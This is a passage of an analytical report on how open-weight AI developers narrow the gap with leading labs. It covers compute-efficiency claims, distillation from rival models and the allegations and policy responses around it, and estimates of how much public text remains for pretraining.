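Magic reports much larger compute savings than Moonshot's. It says that in September 2026 it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. It attributes this to tens of changes in the model's design, the training procedure and the choice of data, but hasn't published them.

Magic compared the models on how well they predicted text it had kept out of its own training data. The texts included private program code, recent and rarely cited research papers, and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. The saving relative to V4-Pro was 48-fold on code, 45-fold on papers and 127-fold on mathematics. Relative to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was smaller, between 15-fold and 47-fold. Another company, Fireworks, checked the open models' scores, but Magic chose the tests and is the only source for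 its own model's scores.

A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily useful. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the $500,000 model solved 31% of a private set of competition problems, while the finished V4-Pro solved 65%. V4-Pro presumably had far more reinforcement learning, so the comparison is unfair to Magic. A model with ten times the budget solved 72%, close to Kimi K3's 75%, using only about a sixth of V4-Pro's pretraining compute.

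The price also excludes the research behind the model. Magic lists three earlier large models, which together took about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 40 times as much as the cheap model and two-thirds as much as V4-Pro. A company pays for this research once and can reuse the resulting recipe, but a newcomer with only $500,000 couldn't have developed it.

If Magic is right, a small team can overcome much more than a tenfold disadvantage in compute against developers who use the published recipes. This is encouraging for small teams but less so for open models, which are the ones Magic says it has beaten. Nobody outside the leading companies can run the same test on the pretrained versions of Claude or GPT, so these companies may already have made similar savings. They can certainly run more experiments than Magic. A developer who found such a recipe would have a strong reason to keep it secret, because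 publishing it would give rivals with more chips the same savings.

### Open developers with plenty of money

The argument that open developers will lag because they have less compute applies only while they are poor, and some are not. Amazon, Nvidia and Meta all release open-weight models. Amazon rents out computing capacity on an enormous scale, including to Anthropic, Nvidia makes the chips, and Meta is one of the richest companies in the world.

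So far, Amazon's and Nvidia's money hasn't put them in front. Amazon's Ergo was almost three times as far behind the proprietary frontier as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra with about two-thirds as much compute as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, although it could presumably have used far more. In Magic's tests, Nemotron predicted the mathematical solutions better than V4-Pro, but it solved only 27% of the competition problems. Magic suspects that Nemotron's post-training was weaker.

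Rich companies that develop open-weight models have other uses for their chips, so the teams building those models may get only a small share of the computing power, and they also need to know how to use it well. Still, if an open-weight model takes the lead outright, it is more likely to come from one of these companies than from a Chinese start-up with a tenth of the leaders' chips.

### If AI does the research

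The compute disadvantage has stayed fairly stable as a ratio so far, but Ho warns that it could start to grow if AI systems take over more of the research.

In the most dramatic version, AI improves its own methods so quickly that progress accelerates without any new chips. This can happen only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Below that threshold, the improvements fade out. The estimates that Epoch AI reviews fall on both sides of it.

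Limited compute may slow the process. AI systems that do research have to test their ideas, as human researchers do, and if the best methods show their value only at large scale, having many more ideas is of little use without the chips to test them. Forethought examines this constraint using an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. With the actual growth in compute, the efficiency of methods doubled about every 7 months. Had training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of the improvement would have come from the Transformer. Forethought adds that the future could be different, because larger training runs may make possible kinds of improvement that nobody has been able to look for yet.

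A shortage of chips for experiments would slow the followers more than the leaders, because the followers have less compute for running AI researchers and for testing what those researchers suggest.

The follower in the earlier example has a remaining disadvantage of 2.5-fold and lags by about five months. If AI research raised the leader's yearly growth in effective compute from tenfold to twentyfold and did nothing for the follower, the lag would grow to about six and a half months after one year and about nine months after two. At that rate open models would not catch up, though the leader would still be far from a runaway lead.

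The follower would probably benefit too, however, because open developers can use their own models for research, or one another's, and the best of these are only months behind. If both sides' growth rose to twentyfold, the disadvantage would stay at 2.5-fold and the lag would shrink to under four months. The effect on the race therefore depends on whether a half-year-old model can do most of the same research and whether its owner has the chips to test the results.

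## How much open developers gain by copying the leaders

The leading open developers seem to have offset a factor of 1.6 to 4.6 of their tenfold disadvantage in compute. Copying may account for some of that. A follower can use methods that the leaders have published or outsiders have worked out, hire people who know the methods, or train on the answers of the leaders' models.

### Methods and people

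Reasoning models show how quickly a method can spread. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but kept most details of its training secret. 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho mentions hearing that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement, so its head start was longer than either figure.

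A copy made from an outline can also be worse than the original. The academic team's imitation of AlphaFold 2 scored 80% on a standard measure of how closely a predicted protein shape matches the real one, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute, which may explain part of the difference.

People who change jobs can bring details that no paper contains. Lambert says it is accepted in Silicon Valley that researchers also discuss the latest technical secrets with friends after work. But hiring doesn't obviously favour the followers. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but others have moved in the opposite direction, and the leaders pay more. Ho estimates that a junior researcher typically earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American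 institutions stay there.

The leaders can also use methods that open developers publish, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers explain far more than the leaders' publications do. Ho therefore doubts that borrowed methods do much to offset a tenfold disadvantage. Training on a rival's outputs is more promising, because the developer with the weaker model has the most to gain. Some American developers train on Chinese models' outputs. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

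### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, which three Google researchers described in 2015, a small model learns to match the probability that a large one gives to every possible next token. A customer of a hosted service sees only the tokens the model outputs, so a rival has to learn from the finished text instead.

The developer first gathers prompts, typically about a million. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that this is now often the hardest part, especially if the developer wants to reuse the same tasks for reinforcement learning later. The developer then sends the prompts to the stronger model and saves the answers, which are much more useful if they include the model's reasoning, the long working-out before the final answer. Next, the developer discards bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests.

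The weaker model, or student, then trains on what is left by predicting each next token, much as it did in pretraining. An answer of 5,000 tokens gives it 5,000 small corrections, whereas an attempt of the same length in reinforcement learning may receive only one score at the end. The student learns its teacher's habits along with its skills, and Lambert gives this as the reason some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

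Developers also use stronger models to remove errors from training data and to grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

Choosing a teacher model is hard, and sometimes a teacher's answers make the student worse. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from, and that Olmo's developers had great difficulty switching to stronger teachers.

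### What the experiments show

DeepSeek tested distillation when it released R1. It put together about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, and used them to fine-tune several smaller models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The scores below come from Epoch AI. AIME is a hard mathematics competition for American school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

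| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of the four models got 91% of R1's score on AIME and 97% of its score on MATH. It uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, but R1, a mixture of experts, stores 671 billion in total, about 20 times as many as the smaller model.

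Scores drop unevenly as the student shrinks. The smallest model still gets 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of it on AIME. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A very small model can apparently learn to solve routine problems but has too little capacity for harder ones, or for the knowledge that GPQA requires. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. This limit matters to people who want a strong model on a laptop, but much less to Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as R1.

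Ho also found that other models needed several times as much pretraining compute as the distilled models to reach the same scores on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. The large difference between these results suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide, so Ho looked for evidence covering a wider range of abilities.

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with a sixth of the pretraining compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo's training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, suggest a similar gain. They may have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the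 mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

Ho guesses from this that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, though probably not ten times. Ho calls the evidence patchy, and none of it comes from a developer trying to copy a rival's best model at full size.

### What Anthropic alleged

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek's employees had collected its models' outputs despite its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made a similar accusation against three Chinese companies. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent.

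The token estimates below use a range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which Lambert suggested the next day in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Estimated tokens | What Anthropic thinks the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |
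| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and tool use |

Ho's estimate for MiniMax is lower, at 100 billion tokens, because Ho assumes 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is still 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens and a set ten times larger would be reasonable. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect because it was so small.

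This text is valuable more for its quality than for the computing needed to write it. If Claude had as many active parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro, producing 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls, which it argued the findings justified.

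The most detailed replies came from researchers outside the accused companies. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when journalists asked them in November about distillation. Some people in China have acknowledged the practice. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and reports that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread.

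The alleged volume has grown since. Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reports. In September it said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges it linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). It is unclear how many of those produced usable answers.

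### Whether Chinese models depend on it

Lambert has come to think distillation matters less. On 17 February he credited it with much of open models' success in keeping up. A week later, in response to Anthropic's statement, he wrote that it was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training. In July he judged that distillation had contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3.

Copying the leaders has limits mainly because reinforcement learning plays a growing role in training. Another model's attempts are full of steps that the model being trained would rarely take, so scoring them does little to show what it should change. It therefore has to generate its own attempts, which a developer can't get from a rival. Lambert says generating them accounts for most of the compute that reinforcement learning uses.

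The timing also makes it less likely that K3 is a copy of the best American model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3. Lambert thinks that was too late for Fable 5's outputs to have had any real effect on K3's training, though they could help train later models.

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) makes a similar case. Beren, who works at the American AI company Zyphra, regards distilled text as mainly a way to get reinforcement learning started. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task once in 10,000 tries and makes 16 attempts at each task. It will succeed at least once on only about one task in 600, and it learns nothing from the rest. If imitating a stronger model first raises its success rate to 5%, it will succeed at least once on 56% of the tasks.

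Beren argues that developers could get started without copying the leaders' models. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate, and it worked, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same. In Beren's view, developers copy models because it is much cheaper, and losing access would not slow them greatly.

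CNAS disagrees, arguing that a small advantage at the start could grow. A model that begins with better examples can solve more of the tasks in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder problems. Developers can then use its improved answers in pretraining the next model. CNAS adds that the companies using distillation are technically skilled, well funded and in fierce competition, so they would be unlikely to put so much effort into it if it weren't paying off. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large, because something as cheap as distillation can be worth doing for a small gain.

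Outsiders cannot tell from test scores how much open developers gain by copying the leaders. Chinese models do better on science and coding than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract. But CNAS concedes that the same pattern would appear if the developers had put their limited resources into the most useful skills. A direct test would require training the same large model twice, with and without distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

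Events in November 2026 came closer to a test. Z.ai missed its target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites another source, who said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot too and that it had begun to use Google's and Meta's models instead.

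The News International reports that in October DeepSeek's researchers privately estimated that if the company lost all access to distillation, it would be nine months behind the best American models instead of three to six. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, those extra three to six months imply that distillation multiplies DeepSeek's effective compute by 1.8 to 3.2. With fortyfold growth, the range is 2.5 to 6.3. Both ranges are roughly in line with Ho's guess, which was based on quite different evidence.

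The estimate is a second-hand report of an internal guess, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek had used Claude far less than the others. But together with the delays, it suggests that Beren was too dismissive and that distillation saves the Chinese companies some months. That could be true even if, as Lambert believes, most of the work behind K3 was Moonshot's own. It doesn't show how long losing distillation would set the companies back. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot, because large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products.

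### What the leaders can do about it

Hiding a model's reasoning removes the most valuable part of its answers. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start, and Google stopped showing Gemini's after a period of openness, probably for this reason. Anthropic added further protection for Claude's reasoning in October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Hiding the reasoning also prevents customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

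The companies can also restrict who uses their models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and has tightened its checks on some kinds of account. It also runs software that looks for patterns typical of distillation, such as huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

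A company can go further and keep rivals from seeing a model's answers by delaying its release or offering it only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But the company then goes without revenue from most customers during the delay, and competitors may release something as good in the meantime. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling direct access to its models, and thinks that cutting off distillation completely is close to impossible.

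A follower needs only one good model to learn from. When OpenAI and Anthropic made copying harder, Moonshot reportedly turned to other American companies. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, and no one can cut off access to those. Chinese developers can also learn from one another's open models, so a skill that one of them has copied can spread to the rest. Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore delay followers without stopping them, unless those companies' models have abilities that followers can't learn from any other available model.

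The teacher model's ability doesn't strictly limit the student's, either. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. In principle, a follower could also build a model better than the one it learned from, though the leader would usually have a newer one by then.

### The law and the American government

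Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found that organizations in China were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. The article notes that distillation is not illegal in itself.

The companies' main complaint is breach of contract. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the activity a violation of their terms of service because it was meant to train competing models. Such terms have existed for years. Lambert wrote in February that academics and small developers had once worried about them a lot, but that no company had taken action against any academic or small developer. A contract is probably also hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

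In April 2026 the American government began to treat distillation as a matter of national security. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and promised to help companies defend themselves. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. Officials have tried not to condemn all distillation. LawAI quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

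The government has been slower to act. Zhou found that by mid-October it had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation or put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over it. A listing would have required American companies to get a licence before supplying the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly asked for restrictions on open models linked to unauthorized distillation. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) objects that the companies can protect themselves, because they already control who can use their models and how much.

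tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that distillation deserves particular attention because it is comparatively easy to fix. But the Commerce Department's rule of 19 November restricts the Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, not their use of American models. It also makes the effect of the safeguards harder to measure. If GLM-5.5 slips into 2027, Z.ai will have lost access to both chips and teachers, and outsiders will struggle to tell which loss caused the delay.

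## How much public text is left, and how far it can be stretched

Researchers at Epoch AI have twice forecast when developers would run out of public text. Their first forecast, of around 2024, was wrong. Their second puts the date between 2026 and 2032.

### From 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

The first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), compared the growth of training datasets with the supply of high-quality text. It assumed that this supply was roughly 10 trillion tokens, about half from web pages and half from curated collections such as books and scientific papers. One projection continued the historical growth of datasets and gave a median date of mid-2024 for using up the high-quality text. The other estimated how much text developers would want for the compute they could afford, and its median date was early 2024.

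Developers have since gone well past that total. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than three times what the forecast allowed for.

Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate in 2024 for two reasons. First, later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can train models better than curated collections do. There is far more web text, so this raised the estimate about fivefold. Second, other experiments showed that models can train on the same text several times and learn nearly as much each time, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together these corrections raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The new central estimate is a little higher, at 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

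The first forecast failed in a way the forecasters had half expected. They called their assumptions unrealistic because the projections left out any major improvement in how efficiently models use data. They mentioned better ways of extracting good text from poor sources as one likely improvement. They saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI models by 2040.

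The figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once. Dividing it by two to five leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. The leader in the earlier capped-data example, who wanted 183 trillion tokens, would therefore have to repeat some of the text. Multiplying the 300 trillion by four to account for repeated passes would count the same benefit twice.

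The estimate covers public text written by people, so it leaves out private messages, images, video and text written by machines. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of only about 3% a year for web text, which would add 9 trillion tokens a year to a stock of 300 trillion. The compute that developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year.

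### Why overtraining brings the date forward

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if developers kept to about 20 tokens per parameter, the stock of public text would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a scale they expected somebody to reach in 2028. But most developers train on more tokens per parameter than that, which uses more text for the same compute.

The size of the effect follows from C = 6ND. Suppose a developer uses k times the recommended amount of text per parameter, so that D = 20kN. Substituting for N gives

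C = 0.3D²/k

If D is the whole stock of text, the compute at which the developer runs out is inversely proportional to k. It falls from 5 × 10^28 FLOP to 10^28 with fivefold overtraining and to 5 × 10^26 with hundredfold overtraining.

If compute grows fourfold a year, fivefold overtraining brings forward the date when public text runs out by about 1.2 years, and hundredfold overtraining brings it forward by about 3.3 years. Villalobos and colleagues got similar results with a more detailed model, in which fivefold overtraining moves the date from 2028 to 2027 and hundredfold overtraining moves it to 2025. They also modelled a developer's revenues and costs, and found that overtraining by as much as a hundredfold could be the most profitable choice, depending on how much demand grows as models improve. Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B about tenfold.

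Tokens per parameter in open-weight models grew by a factor of 3.1 a year, and by August 2025 recent models were overtrained about twentyfold. By the same arithmetic, a developer that overtrained twentyfold and had as much compute as the leaders would use up the stock of public text in about 2026.

### Whether anyone has run short yet

Most leading open developers have less compute than the industry's leaders, so they still have more text available than they need. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which is about a ninth of the central estimate of public text, or between a fifth and a little over half of the distinct text. That is about 670 tokens for each of the model's 49 billion active parameters. The table shows how much text a developer would want at that ratio and at the standard one.

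| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted at 20 per parameter | Tokens wanted at 670 per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (about DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 6 trillion | 33 trillion |
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 106 trillion |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 334 trillion |
| 10^28 | 183 trillion | 1,057 trillion |

A developer that trained the way DeepSeek does, but with ten times the compute, would use a third of the stock of public text. With a hundred times the compute, it would need more text than the stock contains.

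Such a developer could go further by overtraining less. With 10^27 FLOP and only 100 trillion tokens, it could train a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters instead of 0.5 trillion. The loss might be lower, since the ratio of tokens to parameters would be closer to the optimum, but each token the model produced would cost more than three times as much. A shortage of text would therefore probably raise the cost of running models before it affected their quality.

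The leading proprietary developers don't publish the size of their datasets. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. If a model pretrained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more is 100 times overtrained, its developer has already reached the limit that Villalobos and colleagues projected for 2025, and has presumably found other data.

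There is also weak evidence that open developers are reaching a limit. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in spring 2025, and DeepSeek used slightly less for V4-Pro a year later. Two datasets are too few to tell whether good text is getting harder to find or these companies simply preferred to use their extra compute for reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's loss record

If a lack of text were holding back the leading models, their pretraining loss should be levelling off. Outsiders couldn't check this until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and agree on safety standards.

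OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, another name for the same average negative logarithm. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 gave a typical correct token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the third model about 47%.

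Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in the three years before February 2026 and by 0.12 in the nine months after.

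The break is clearer in individual models than in the averages. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

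*gw's Shortform*, by a LessWrong user (gw, 2026), offers an explanation for both the flat part of the record and the fall that doesn't depend on OpenAI having run out of useful text, as the flat part alone might have suggested. In gw's account, OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research paying off at the same time. OpenAI also had a backlog of chips it hadn't yet fully used in pretraining. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left time for another increase in scale.

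gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks it is the explanation that others have to beat, and that METR should have included it. It does fit the timing well. It also makes a prediction, since a backlog can be cleared only once. If the loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, delayed research will no longer be enough to explain it.

Either way, a lack of text hadn't stalled OpenAI's pretraining, since the loss fell in early 2026 without any sudden growth in the public web. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws the same conclusion about pretraining but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data. Some of the new data may well have been private or synthetic, so the lower loss doesn't show that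 public text is plentiful.

On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and it also falls over time. Companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so the two sets of numbers don't show whose models predict better.

### What a test on code can show about prose

OpenAI measured its losses on a small set of files from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training, so its record of those losses is a poor test of whether prose is running out. A company that had used every book and web page could still lower its loss on code by training on more code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models concentrate more on code.

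The way OpenAI counts tokens may also distort the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company switched to a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with about twice the vocabulary. Larger vocabularies contain longer tokens, which carry more information and are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the same text equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the curve understates the progress made after GPT-4 and exaggerates the later acceleration.

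Anyone can measure the losses of open-weight models, so these models provide some evidence about the difference between code and prose. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested the base versions of 19 reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, so models that predicted code well generally predicted web text well too. That weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and the correlation could arise because much larger models are better at predicting every kind of text. OpenAI could still have improved its code prediction more than its prose prediction from one model to the next.

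The same study helps show how much a shortage of pretraining text could matter. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) came without their base models getting better at predicting text. Similarly, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

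If a shortage of text stopped all improvement in base models, open developers might therefore keep about half their recent pace of progress. This is a rough guess, because that half may also depend on a steady supply of better base models.

### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more out of text by choosing it well. Patel and Han tried to measure how much this has contributed to pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a public recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. They then combined recipes and collections from different years to train small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing losses would have been unfair when the models had trained on different text.

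At 10^19 FLOP, the better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Over six years, that is an average efficiency gain of about 51% a year from data and 24% a year from recipes. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them together accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. A developer could therefore benefit from the new data without adopting the new recipe.

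The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The later ones draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to recognize the text that improves a model most. But a training run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens under the 20-to-1 rule, and even the 2019 collection had that many, so most of the twelvefold gain must have come from better text rather than more text.

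The result may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so every poor page in its training data does harm, while a large one may be able to absorb plenty of bad text along with the good. They also think their test understates the value of the recipes, because many improvements in model design didn't save compute at small scale but made it possible to train very large models, for example by keeping training stable.

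Filtering also reduces the amount of text available. A developer that keeps only the best tenth of its text has to train on that tenth ten times to fill the same training run. Heavily overtrained models need so much text that strict filtering could mean dozens of passes, and Patel and Han cite research in which this worked less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They point out that there is no second internet to draw on, and that selecting from a fixed collection can improve it only so far. If synthetic data can't extend the supply, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they say they have no particular reason to think that will happen.

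### Reading the same text more than once

The simplest way to stretch a dataset is to read it again. Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that about four passes cost little, also gave a formula for the value of repetition. If a developer has U tokens of distinct text and reads them r more times after the first pass, the whole is worth as much as

D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

tokens of new text. Four passes (r = 3) are worth 3.7 times U, or 93% of what the same amount of new text would be worth. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times U. However many passes the developer makes, the text is never worth more than 16.4 times U.

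Four passes over a stock of 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens would be as useful as one pass over 220 to 560 trillion distinct tokens. But each repeated pass takes as much compute as training on the same number of new tokens, so four passes over the stock take four times as much compute as one pass with the same model.

The formula is also too optimistic about large numbers of passes, because it implies that another pass can never do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same sentences often enough starts to memorize them and gets worse at predicting unfamiliar text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this and excluded most of the runs that overfitted when they fitted the formula.

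### Spending compute to save text

Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked what a developer should do with very little text and unlimited compute. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, or about 160 million words. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on that much text would have only 10 million parameters.

With ordinary settings, both larger models and extra passes eventually made the results worse. The researchers fixed this mainly with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A pattern that occurs in many texts is reinforced often enough to survive the shrinking, while a detail memorized from one sentence tends to fade. For the largest models, the best weight decay was more than 30 times the standard value. Larger models then gave lower losses, as they do when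 text is plentiful.

The researchers also trained several models separately, each from a different random starting point and with the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models predicted text better than they estimated a single, infinitely large model would.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | How much text the standard method would need |
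|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, tuned | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, estimated limit for one infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ensembles as well, estimated limit | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and using it was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

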